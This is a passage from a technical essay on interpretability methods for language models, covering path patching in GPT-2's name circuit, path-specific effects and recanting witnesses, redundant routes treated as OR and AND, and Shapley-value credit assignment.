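where each signal counts as 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is inverted, and a random token signal counts as 0.

| Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
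| Inverted | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Inverted | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 7% of the original score. The formula's predictions are too low in every row, by 0.28 on average, and adding 0.28 to each would reduce the error to about 3%. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When both are inverted, the model scores "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it normally scores "Mary" above "John".

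The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two "Johns" rather than their absolute positions in the text. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition outputs with those from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between the "Johns", the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). In the example sentence, the signal would mean roughly "six tokens before the second John".

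They then applied the same idea to the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that the same change to the S-inhibition heads caused. Replacing them with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. So the two groups together supply nearly all of the position signal that matters for the answer and very little of the token signal.

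The token signal must come from elsewhere, probably from the second "John" itself. The S-inhibition heads attend to that position, where the residual stream has contained the name since the first layer. This would be a third route into the same heads, carrying different information.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate token heads differently, as writing both the position and the identity of the repeated name. The two accounts are compatible if the duplicate token heads write the name but the S-inhibition heads can get it without them. A probe might then read the name from the output of head 3.0, even though replacing that part of the output would have almost no effect on the answer.

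These experiments replaced the whole outputs of heads, so the 88% includes any effect that the position signal has through components other than the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues also give no separate figures for the duplicate token heads and the induction heads, so the results do not show that each group carries mainly position. To test this, one would patch only the edges from one group to the S-inhibition values, once with the position altered and once with the name altered, and then do the same for the other group.

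The results for the S-inhibition heads also show that a single route can carry two signals, since the edge from these heads to the name movers' queries conveys both position and name. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones changes both signals, so path patching gives the edge one score for their combined effect. To separate them, the experimenter needs a replacement sentence that changes only one.

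### When edge scores separate two routes

Path patching can tell two routes apart only if they differ in at least one edge of the graph that the experimenter has chosen. The duplicate token and induction routes differ when each attention head is a node, but patching the whole residual stream at the second "John" just before layer 7 can't separate them, because the two signals have already been summed. Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLP layers, so distinguishing a direct connection from one that passes through an MLP layer would require a graph with those layers as nodes too.

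The replacement input also has to change both signals. If it has three different names, a duplicate token head has no earlier copy to attend to and an induction head finds no match, so both signals lose the position of the first "John". If it had another repeated name in the same two places, the position would stay the same, and both edges would score close to zero even though they carry the information the model uses.

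Finally, the two signals must have roughly additive effects on the score. In the example with signals of 2 and 1, patching both edges lowers the score by 3, the sum of the separate effects, so we can say that one route contributes twice as much as the other. If the receiver saturates, patching either edge alone may not change the score, even though patching both would ruin the answer.

The value inputs of the S-inhibition heads suit this requirement well. Patching the values does not change the queries or keys, so the attention weights of these heads stay fixed, and each head's output is a sum of its values with those weights. Two changes to the values therefore add up, apart from the effects of the rescaling step and the MLP layers along the way. The signal then enters the queries of the name movers, and attention weights do not generally respond in proportion to a change in the query. In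 the six-dataset results, the effects of the position and token signals were close to additive over a wide range, which is encouraging. But those results concern two kinds of content in the output of the S-inhibition heads, and the question here is whether the effects of two routes into those heads add up.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* provides some evidence on whether the effects of separate routes add up. When the researchers removed signals from two parallel connections, the joint effect was often close to the sum of the separate effects. It often was not for connections that followed one another on the same path, as one would expect, since cutting a path in a second place does little further damage. However, they removed only the part of a signal that steers attention, which usually changed the size of the stream vector by less than 1%, and almost any smooth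 function is nearly additive for such small changes. Replacing everything a head sends is a bigger change, and the knockout results above suggest that the effects of the duplicate token and induction routes may not add up when one route is lost completely. Patching both groups' edges to the S-inhibition values together would test this directly, but Wang and colleagues do not report doing so.

Even when the scores do add up, they are averages over name sentences, half with the order "Mary and John … John" and half with "John and Mary … John". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence and finds that GPT-2 uses different circuits for the two orders. Name mover 9.9, for instance, does the same job in both but relies on different incoming signals. The balance between the duplicate token and induction routes could also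 differ between the orders, and the average score would then describe neither order well. Computing the edge scores separately for each order would show whether the balance differs.

These conditions can hold even if both routes send exactly the same vector. Suppose each sends it with a strength of 1.5. Once the stream has added the two contributions, no probe or patch applied to the sum can recover how much came from each. Path patching changes one contribution before the addition, so it still gives each route a score of 1.5. The scores are equal because both routes carry the signal, and the model uses both. But routes with equal scores may carry different content. Patching a route that conveys the name could lower the logit difference by exactly as much as patching one that conveys the position, and only replacement inputs that alter one fact at a time would distinguish them.

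## What if the two routes share a connection?

In the name circuit, the duplicate token route and the induction route are separate only as far as the S-inhibition heads. Both signals enter the values of those heads and then travel along the same edges to the name movers. Patching the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9 therefore changes both signals. Patching the edge from duplicate token head 3.0 to 8.6 changes only the duplicate token signal, but the change spreads to everything that reads from 8.6. If the duplicate token signal mattered for one name mover and the induction signal for another, these edge scores might not show it.

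### Why a list of edges does not determine the paths

Suppose components A and B each send a signal to M, and M sends its output to R and S, which both add to the score. This graph has four edges and four paths. Both signals are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the replacement input. M outputs a vector of two numbers, A's signal followed by B's.

R and S could use this vector in different ways. In a parallel model, R adds the first number to the score and S adds the second. In a crossed model, R adds the second and S adds the first. In a mixed model, each adds half of the first number and half of the second. The clean score is 2 in every case, and the table shows how much the score drops when the experimenter patches one edge or one path.

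| Patched | Parallel | Crossed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A→M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge B→M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge M→R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge M→S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path A→M→R | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Path A→M→S | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Path B→M→R | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Path B→M→S | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four edges matter equally in all three models, but A's signal never affects the score through S in the parallel model and affects it only through S in the crossed model. In these linear models, each edge score is the sum of two path scores, and many different sets of path scores give the same sums.

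A transformer component writes a vector of hundreds of numbers, and later components can read different parts of it, so R and S can use different mixtures of A and B. If M wrote a single number and everything stayed linear, R and S would have to use the same mixture, and the ambiguity would disappear.

Patching several edges together helps to some extent. If the experimenter patches A→M and M→S in the same run, only the path B→M→R stays intact, and the remaining score is 0, 1 or 0.5 depending on the model. But no choice of edges leaves only A→M→R and B→M→S intact, because those two paths together use all four edges, so the experimenter cannot test the parallel model as a whole by patching edges.

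### Giving each path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the network so that each component's output goes to only one later component. They copy any component whose output several later components use, along with everything upstream of it, once for each of those later components. They continue until they have copied the input too, so that each copy of the input belongs to exactly one path.

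In their small network, f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, both f₁ and the output use the sum f₀(x) + x. Copying this sum, and then copying the input inside each copy, gives

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Here x₀ goes straight to the output, x₁ goes through f₀ alone, x₂ through f₁ alone, and x₃ through f₀ and then f₁. If all four inputs are the same, the formula gives the original output. To test the hypothesis that f₁ does not use f₀'s output, the experimenter sets only x₃ to the replacement input and checks whether the output stays the same.

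In this network, patching x₃ is the same as patching the edge from f₀ to f₁, because only one path contains that edge. The graph with M shows what copying adds. There the score becomes

R(M(A(x₁), B(x₂))) + S(M(A(x₃), B(x₄)))

and M appears twice. Under the parallel hypothesis, x₁ and x₄ get the clean input while x₂ and x₃ get the replacement. The score then stays at 2 if the model really is parallel, but it falls to 0 if the model is crossed and to 1 if it is mixed.

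By default, all the unimportant paths get the same replacement input. This saves computation, because the software can calculate f₀(x′) once and reuse it, and it keeps the activations more realistic. Suppose three components compute the same function f and a later layer averages their outputs. With one replacement input the average is f(x′), but with three different ones it might be a value that no single input would produce. A shared replacement also lets paths cancel. If f₀(x) is roughly −x, the path through f₀ and the path around it each have a large effect, but together they contribute almost nothing. Using the same replacement on both preserves this cancellation, so they count as jointly unimportant.

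### The recanting witness

The copied network computes what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the two definitions agree exactly if the paths that get the replacement input are the ones whose effect we want to measure. Researchers in other fields often cannot estimate such an effect, because some variable lies both on the path of interest and on a route around it, as M does here.

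*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients may take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. All of these affect survival directly except the headaches. Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. The answer requires two values of pneumonia for the same patient. Pneumonia's direct effect on survival depends on whether the patient gets it with AZT, while antibiotic use depends on whether the patient would have had it without AZT.

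Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position, here pneumonia, a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers has no recanting witness, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. The researcher can therefore hold headaches at the value they would have without AZT.

They prove that if there is a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment do not determine the effect. If there is none and no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones, experiments are enough to determine it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the condition as a requirement that each edge leaving the treatment carry only one treatment value. In the antibiotics question, the edge from AZT to pneumonia would have to carry both "treated" and "untreated".

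The proof uses two models that no experiment can distinguish. We can illustrate them with a drug and a complication that two thirds of patients get with the drug and one third get without it. In the first model, two thirds of patients get the complication only with the drug and the other third get it only without the drug. In the second, one third always get it, one third never do, and one third get it only with the drug. A trial would find the same rates in both, but only the second model has patients who never get the complication. Avin and colleagues add an outcome that depends on both whether a patient would get the complication with the drug and whether they would get it without. The probability of one result is then 0 in the first model and 1/6 in the second.

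A shared connection only interferes with dividing an effect between the paths. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a treatment that changes a variable Z, which affects the outcome both directly and through a mediator. Under standard assumptions, researchers can estimate the combined effect of both paths through Z by comparing the outcome before and after switching both. They generally cannot estimate the outcome when only one path is switched.

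In a neural network, the experimenter can run M on both inputs, so nothing corresponds to a patient's unknown type. This matters for nearly every patching experiment because recanting witnesses are normal in transformers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream always provides a way around the patched component.

M still has to take two values at once, which is awkward. To test A→M→S, the experimenter gives S an output of M computed with A's replacement signal, and gives R the clean output. If a later component reads from both R and S, it receives a combination that may never occur on a real sentence. The copy of M that feeds S also combines A's replacement signal with B's clean one. If M multiplies its two inputs, the path from A may have a large effect when B's signal is clean and none when B's signal is replaced.

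So when M is nonlinear, there may be no fact about how much of its output belongs to A. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to divide the output anyway. An MLP layer receives the sum of the attention output and the earlier residual stream x, and they write

mlp(attn + x) = mlp(attn) + mlp(x) + compensation

The equation always holds because the compensation term is, by definition, whatever is left over, and that can be the whole output. Suppose mlp(z) is z − 1 when z is above 1 and zero otherwise, and that attn and x are both 1. The layer outputs 1, but each input by itself would produce 0, so the compensation term accounts for all of the output.

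They build their paths without the compensation terms. Removing the 466 paths they selected for induction in GPT-2 small changed the next token for almost every test sample, whereas removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This shows that the selected paths matter, but it does not show how much of the model's computation depends on two signals jointly. No single path in their graph can represent that kind of dependence.

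### Two routes for one token in an induction head

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their method on a case where the same token reaches a head by two routes. They studied a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. In text such as "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where the tokenizer splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", an induction head at the second "N" attends to "athan" and copies it as the prediction. From attention patterns, they identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as a previous token head.

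In the standard explanation of induction heads, the query must convey that the current token is "N", the key at "athan" must convey that the token before it was "N", and the value there must convey that the token is "athan". In the simplest version, the query and value get this information directly from the token through the residual stream, a route the researchers call the skip connection, while the key gets its information through head 0.0. All other paths into the induction heads should be unimportant.

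To score this hypothesis, they used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 texts that the model had not seen in training. For each text, they chose another text at random as the replacement input and fed it to the unimportant paths. They then measured how much the model's loss changed at each token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is the average unexplained effect. They compared it with a baseline in which every path through the two induction heads gets the replacement, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average:

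proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect ÷ baseline effect)

A hypothesis scores 100% if the loss stays the same on every token. It scores 0% if it does no better than the claim that the induction heads don't matter, and below 0% if it does worse. The score measures whether the chosen paths are sufficient, so the model may use other paths even when the score is high.

| Paths treated as important | Query | Key | Value | All three |
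|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest explanation | 48.7% | about 53% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Plus first-layer heads at the same position | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Plus up to three recent tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Plus direct matching of repeated tokens by head 1.5 | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The simplest explanation accounted for only 28.2% when the researchers tested all three claims together. They noticed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream, so the induction head can read the token from that copy as well as directly. Adding the eight paths through first-layer heads raised the proportion explained from 48.7% to 72.6% for the query and from 64.1% to 86.2% for the value.

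An edge test could not have isolated this second route, because the edge from a first-layer head to the induction head's query carries information about every token the first-layer head attends to. To keep the current token's contribution and replace the rest, the researchers computed the query on a spliced text, with the last token from the clean text and everything before it from the replacement. The only clean information in this query is the last token's identity, whichever route it took. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence that one piece of content travels by two routes to the same input of one head.

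The gain of 23.9 percentage points for the query does not measure how much the second route contributes by itself. In the first test, the skip connection supplied the correct token while the first-layer heads supplied information about a different text, including a different current token, so the induction head received conflicting signals. Some of the gain may come from removing that conflict rather than from restoring information the head lacked. Restoring the first-layer heads first and the skip connection second might give quite different gains for each route. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not report that test, nor do they separate the effects of the eight first-layer heads.

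The key's score barely improved, from about 53% to 55.8%. For this test the researchers had added the paths from the preceding token through all the first-layer heads, but they had also removed earlier tokens from the previous token head's input. The small gain suggested that those earlier tokens were useful. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens, so the model might match a sequence of two or three tokens instead of one. Allowing up to three recent tokens, the shortest window that worked well, raised the score for the query and key together from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the score for the complete hypothesis from 48.6% to 55.2%.

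To find what was still missing, they gave the replacement input to all paths through head 1.5 that the current hypothesis treated as unimportant, then compared the loss on individual tokens with the original model's. The patched model did worse on names that had appeared earlier in the text, such as "Newport". It sometimes did better where induction leads the original model to a wrong prediction. For instance, when "Newport Folk" appears earlier in the text, the original model predicts "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the text continues with "Jazz".

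The researchers concluded that head 1.5 also performs a cruder kind of copying, which they call parroting. Whatever the current token is, the head attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as proper nouns, and raises the probability that they appear again. Two subsets of the data support this. The hypothesis explained about 76% of the average effect where induction helps (leaving 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907), and about 46% on tokens that had occurred before, excluding the 200 most common (leaving 0.777 against 1.444). These figures probably concern head 1.5 alone, since the baseline on the full dataset is 0.432 here instead of 0.702.

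For parroting, the key has to convey which token is at the position the head attends to. Adding the paths that carry this information to head 1.5's key, both directly and through first-layer heads, brought the final score to 73.5%. The remaining 26.5% is still unexplained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that they may have missed other functions of the induction heads.

A rising score is weak evidence by itself, because the hypothesis that every path matters scores 100% by definition. The increase for the query and value is more convincing because the researchers added only a few paths and had a reason to add them, based on the attention patterns, before they ran the test.

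### Following one path through a larger model

A two-layer model has few enough paths that people can propose hypotheses by hand. In GPT-2 small, a path at a single token position can skip a layer's attention heads or go through one of the 12, then skip the MLP layer or go through it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths through all 12 layers. Paths that move between token positions add many more. The same model has only 28,512 edges between heads.

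Isolating Path Effects, the method of Brunello and colleagues, measures one path at a time without copying the network. Each component on the path passes the next one only the change in its own output, which Brunello and colleagues call a message. The first message is the first component's replacement output minus its clean output, or the negative of its clean output if the experimenter wants to remove the path. The experimenter adds the last message to the final residual stream and measures how the prediction changes.

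Only the components on the path have to run again. In the crossed model above, A's message lowers the first number in M's output by 1 and doesn't change the second. R reads only the second number, so the path A→M→R correctly scores 0.

For a single path, this gives the same result as running the copied network with the replacement input on that path alone. In the small network, the message from f₀ to f₁ is f₀(x′) − f₀(x). Adding it to the clean input f₀(x) + x gives f₀(x′) + x, which is what f₁ receives when only x₃ changes. Before the 2025 method, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) had already passed replacement outputs along a path in this way in *Observable Propagation* to avoid copying the network.

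Both methods still have to choose which paths to measure, and they work backwards from the output. Dunefsky and Cohan keep a fixed number of the best paths at each length and extend only those, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the path length. Brunello and colleagues extend every partial path whose effect is above a threshold. They assume no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when effects cancel. If two extensions of a partial path change the score by +2 and −2, the partial path may score 0, and the search will discard both extensions.

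Brunello and colleagues tried their search on the name task and compared the result with the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand, leaving out the negative name movers. With a threshold of 0.0001, the search recovered 97.5% of the known components but only 47.6% of the known edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger number of possible edges. Part of it may also come from the reference circuit, because Wang and colleagues often patched into whole groups of heads. The two percentages don't show how many other components and edges the search included, and a lower threshold always includes more.

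Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in a public benchmark for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains the benchmark's two measures, both computed over a series of circuits of different sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits contain components that help the model give the right answer, and it can exceed 1 if a circuit favours that answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when the circuits favour the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, a newer model with more layers.

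| Method | GPT-2, names: CPR / CMD | Qwen, names: CPR / CMD | Qwen, multiple choice: CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Patching each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Gradient estimate of edge scores | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Isolating Path Effects, path removed | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Isolating Path Effects, replacement input | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

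On GPT-2, the version with a replacement input did about as well as patching each edge. On Qwen, both versions were only moderately better than chance. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges on Qwen, because extra layers multiply the number of paths and the search keeps returning to the same edges. Scoring every edge would require a threshold so low that the search would be computationally impractical. In their tests on GPT-2, the number of paths grew exponentially as they lowered the threshold, and they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

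The benchmark accepts scores only for edges, so it cannot test the method's distinctive feature, which is that it scores whole paths. To use the benchmark, Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths they found through it. In the graph with A, B and M, this would give the parallel, crossed and mixed models the same four edge scores. A fair test would need a network whose true paths are known, and a question whose answer can differ between two lists of paths that use the same edges.

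The credit method of Chen, Plaat and van Stein produces a list of complete paths from a single run, so it doesn't need to test each path separately. But after the first step back from the output, it divides a head's credit regardless of which part of the head's output the later component uses. If M were an attention head and A and B contributed equally to its attention weights, the method would split the credit equally on the way back from R and again on the way back from S. It would then classify all three models as mixed, although patching the individual paths would still distinguish them.

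## What does the test show when either route would be enough?

Suppose two routes each deliver the position of the first "John" to a receiver that works as well with one copy as with two. Testing one edge at a time would then give both routes a score of zero, as if neither mattered.

### OR, AND and average

The outcome depends on how the receiver combines its inputs. Let each route's signal be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the replacement input. Y(first only) is the score when only the first route carries its clean signal, and the other columns are defined the same way.

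| Receiver | Y(both) | Y(first only) | Y(second only) | Y(neither) | Noising one route | Denoising one route | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Noising the first route lowers the score by Y(both) − Y(second only). Denoising it raises the score by Y(first only) − Y(neither). The last column is the interaction term:

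interaction = Y(both) − Y(first only) − Y(second only) + Y(neither)

The interaction also equals the noising score minus the denoising score, for either route. A negative interaction means that each route can partly substitute for the other, and a positive one means that each route depends on the other for its full effect. The separate scores add up to the joint effect only when the interaction is zero.

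For example, suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5. It falls to 3.2 when we patch the first edge, to 3.1 when we patch the second, and to 0.5 when we patch both. The single-edge scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so together they account for only 0.7 of the 3.0 joint drop, and the interaction is −2.3.

The four scores must come from runs that differ only in whether A and B are patched. Suppose the output is (A or B) and C, where C is a third input. Noising A alone changes nothing because B is still there. Denoising A in a run on the replacement input also changes nothing, because C is still missing. So both tests give zero for A, and likewise for B. To see the OR, the experimenter has to keep C clean and patch A alone, B alone, and then both.

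Averaging over inputs can also hide the pattern. If the receiver behaves like an OR on half the sentences and like an AND on the other half, the average noising and denoising scores are both 0.5 and the average interaction is 0. A receiver that averages the two routes gives the same results.

In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the knockout results suggest that the duplicate token and induction routes are closer to an AND than to an OR. The interaction is 3.10 − 0.60 − 0.97 = 1.53, plus the score with both groups of heads knocked out, so it is positive unless that score is −1.53 or lower. Part of the interaction could come from one group feeding into the other.

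### Why the smallest circuit can be the wrong one

When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, philosophers speak of overdetermination. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny model to prove that a common way of evaluating circuits cannot resolve such cases. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

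The model's input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. The four candidate circuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To run a circuit, the experimenter sets every component outside it to 0. A circuit's error is the probability that its output differs from the model's.

In the circuit {A}, B is 0, so the output is A, which equals X, and the error is 0. The error is also 0 for {B}, by the same reasoning, and for {A, B}, which is the model itself, so these three circuits are equally faithful. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong with probability p.

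Researchers usually break such ties by choosing the smallest circuit. Here that rule discards {A, B}, the only candidate that includes both routes, and leaves {A} tied with {B}. Swapping A and B changes nothing about the model, so a rule that treats them alike cannot choose between {A} and {B}. But a preference for the largest faithful circuit also treats A and B alike, and it selects {A, B}, so the paper's claim that no such rule can select a unique explanation is too strong.

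Interventions on single components do break the tie. A circuit that leaves a component out holds it at 0 and therefore ignores any intervention on it, which leads to wrong predictions:

| Input | Intervention | Model's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
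| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. If a share q of the tests sets B to 1, then {A} has an error of at least q(1 − p), because it fails those tests whenever the input is 0. The same argument with A set to 1 rules out {B}.

If 1 is the clean input, the first two rows are noising and the last two are denoising. In this example either pair rejects both small circuits, but only because we know that the model has no other components. Suppose the model might have a third copy, C, and its output might just be C. Noising A or B would then change nothing, as in the OR model. Denoising would distinguish the two models, because restoring A brings back the answer in the OR model but does nothing in the other. Finding no effect from noising either route therefore doesn't show that the two routes back each other up, since both may be irrelevant.

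Adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that fit perfectly, as long as one of the candidates is exactly right. But it is hard to know which interventions to add. In the example, the researchers knew which ones would separate the routes. In a large network, two routes may be redundant on some inputs and not on others, and the researchers leave open how to find interventions that separate them. Testing many kinds of intervention also takes more computation to get a reliable estimate.

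### Sufficient circuits and complete ones

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' score for sets of paths has the same limitation. In their example, several identical components decide a behaviour by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority of the components leaves no unexplained effect, and by default they would prefer such a set to the full one because it is smaller.

With five voters, ten different sets of three are tied as the smallest majority. Voting is also harder to detect than an OR. Noising one voter changes nothing, and neither does denoising one when all five start with the replacement signal. The interaction between two voters is also zero while the other three stay clean, because three clean votes are still a majority. The experimenter has to patch three voters at once to see any effect.

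In a more realistic version, the model uses several rules of thumb that usually agree, and their outputs feed into a function that levels off. A few of them are usually enough to push the function to its limit, so a hypothesis that lists only those few scores almost as well as one that lists them all.

Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, completeness. A complete circuit should behave like the whole model even after the experimenter removes the same components from both. For a circuit C, a model M and a set K of components in C, the incompleteness score is

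|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. It should be small for every K. Suppose a model runs two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and combines their results with an OR. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But if K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still works through C₂.

The name circuit has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible sets K, even ignoring token positions. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each group of heads, and ten sets built one component at a time to maximize the score. The random sets and the groups gave small scores. The sets built to maximize the score reached as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

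They also tested a smaller circuit without the negative name movers or the backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail. Its score was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46, so the smaller circuit is better by faithfulness alone. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads from both the model and the smaller circuit showed that the circuit was incomplete, because the model's score stayed much higher. Both circuits did about equally badly on the sets built to find failures.

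Their test for unnecessary components also allows for redundancy. A component of C₁ makes no difference while C₂ is intact, so they remove C₂ before checking whether the component matters. The same order works for edges, by keeping one route patched while measuring the other.

Two parts of a model that do different jobs across ordinary text may do the same job on the narrow set of inputs that researchers usually study. In all the name sentences, for example, the repeated name is both a duplicate token and the start of a sequence that an induction head can match. This kind of overlap is possible even if, as Wang and colleagues think, training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts.

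### Searching in both directions

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify edges by running the same circuit search once with noising and once with denoising. Edges that only noising finds are AND edges, edges that only denoising finds are OR edges, and edges that both find are ADDER edges, whose effects add up. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same rule to study post-training, the later stages of training a language model.

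Most circuit searches use only noising, and their results on an OR depend on the type of search. A greedy search patches one edge at a time and leaves it patched if the effect is below a threshold. With an OR, patching the first edge changes nothing, so the search leaves it patched. The second edge is now the only one working, so patching it has a large effect and the search keeps it in the circuit. If the search had started with the second edge, it would have kept the first instead.

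A search based on gradients misses both edges. In the toy model that Chen and colleagues use, the OR receiver computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x)

where x is the sum of two signals of 1 each. This function rises until x = 1 and is flat from there on. On the clean input x is 2, so a small change in either signal does nothing and both gradients are zero.

To check the classification in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same receiver on the name task and measured how much the model's output changed, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. Removing one AND edge changed the output about as much as removing two. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges changed the output much more than removing one. The result for single OR edges is not strong evidence, because the noising search had already left these edges out for having little effect. The result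 for AND edges is more informative, because the method does not compare removing one edge with removing two to classify them.

Chen and colleagues then compared circuits from the combined search with circuits of the same size from noising alone, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model's performance more, as expected if it contained more of the alternative routes. The combined search was also more repeatable. On the name task, with 1,000 edges, it reduced the average difference between two circuits found with different random seeds by about 22 edges for a greedy search and about 90 for a search that learns which edges to keep. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the combined circuits' advantage hard to demonstrate.

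The labels also depend on how strict the two searches are. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore make both searches keep the same number of edges, after checking that this produced acceptably few signs of misclassification.

In the name circuit, the OR edges into a receiver nearly always come from heads of the same group. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head, so the redundancy is within the induction route rather than between the induction and duplicate token routes. AND edges usually come from different groups. In one example, an induction head needs both a previous token head and a duplicate token head. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched earlier heads into the queries of the induction heads. The connection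 may be too weak to stand out in their test but strong enough to pass the search's threshold, or it may run through the keys or values.

### Dividing the credit among many paths

Noising measures a route's effect while the other route is intact, and denoising measures it while the other is missing. If k paths lead to the output, each of the other k − 1 can be clean or patched, so one path has 2^(k−1) possible effects, or 8 when there are four paths. These effects are all the same if everything is linear, but otherwise no single patching experiment can measure them all.

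The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, reduces these effects to one number per path. The calculation starts with every path patched and restores them one by one. A path's Shapley value is the change in the output when that path is restored, averaged over all possible orders. The paths' values always add up to the total effect.

With two routes, each route's Shapley value is the average of its noising and denoising scores. This value is 0.5 for both routes in all three rows of the first table, so it divides the credit fairly but cannot show whether the routes combine as an OR, an AND or an average.

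Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, compare Shapley values with path patching in a toy network that computes

d = a + b − ab

On inputs of 0 and 1, the formula is an ordinary OR, since it gives 1 when both inputs are 1. The paper describes it as an approximation of exclusive-or, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1 and would be written a + b − 2ab.

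Each input reaches d by two paths, one direct and one through a component c that supplies the product. Giving every path its own copy of the input turns the formula into a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂. With 0 as the replacement input, the effects are:

| Path | Other paths clean | Other paths patched | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | a | a |
| b → d | b | b | b |
| a → c → d | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b → c → d | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
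| Sum | a + b − 2ab | a + b | a + b − ab |

The two direct paths have the same effect in every context. Each path through c has an effect of −ab in the four contexts where the other path through c is clean, and no effect in the other four. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. The noising scores then add up to 0 and the denoising scores to 2, while the Shapley values add up to the correct total of 1.

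If a and b are both 1, replacing a everywhere doesn't change the output, as with any OR, so a test of the whole input would miss a's effects. Patching its paths separately gives +1 for the direct path and −1 for the path through c, which shows that a is active but its two effects cancel. This cancellation depends on how the network computes the OR. In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, each signal has only one path to the receiver, and its noising score is zero.

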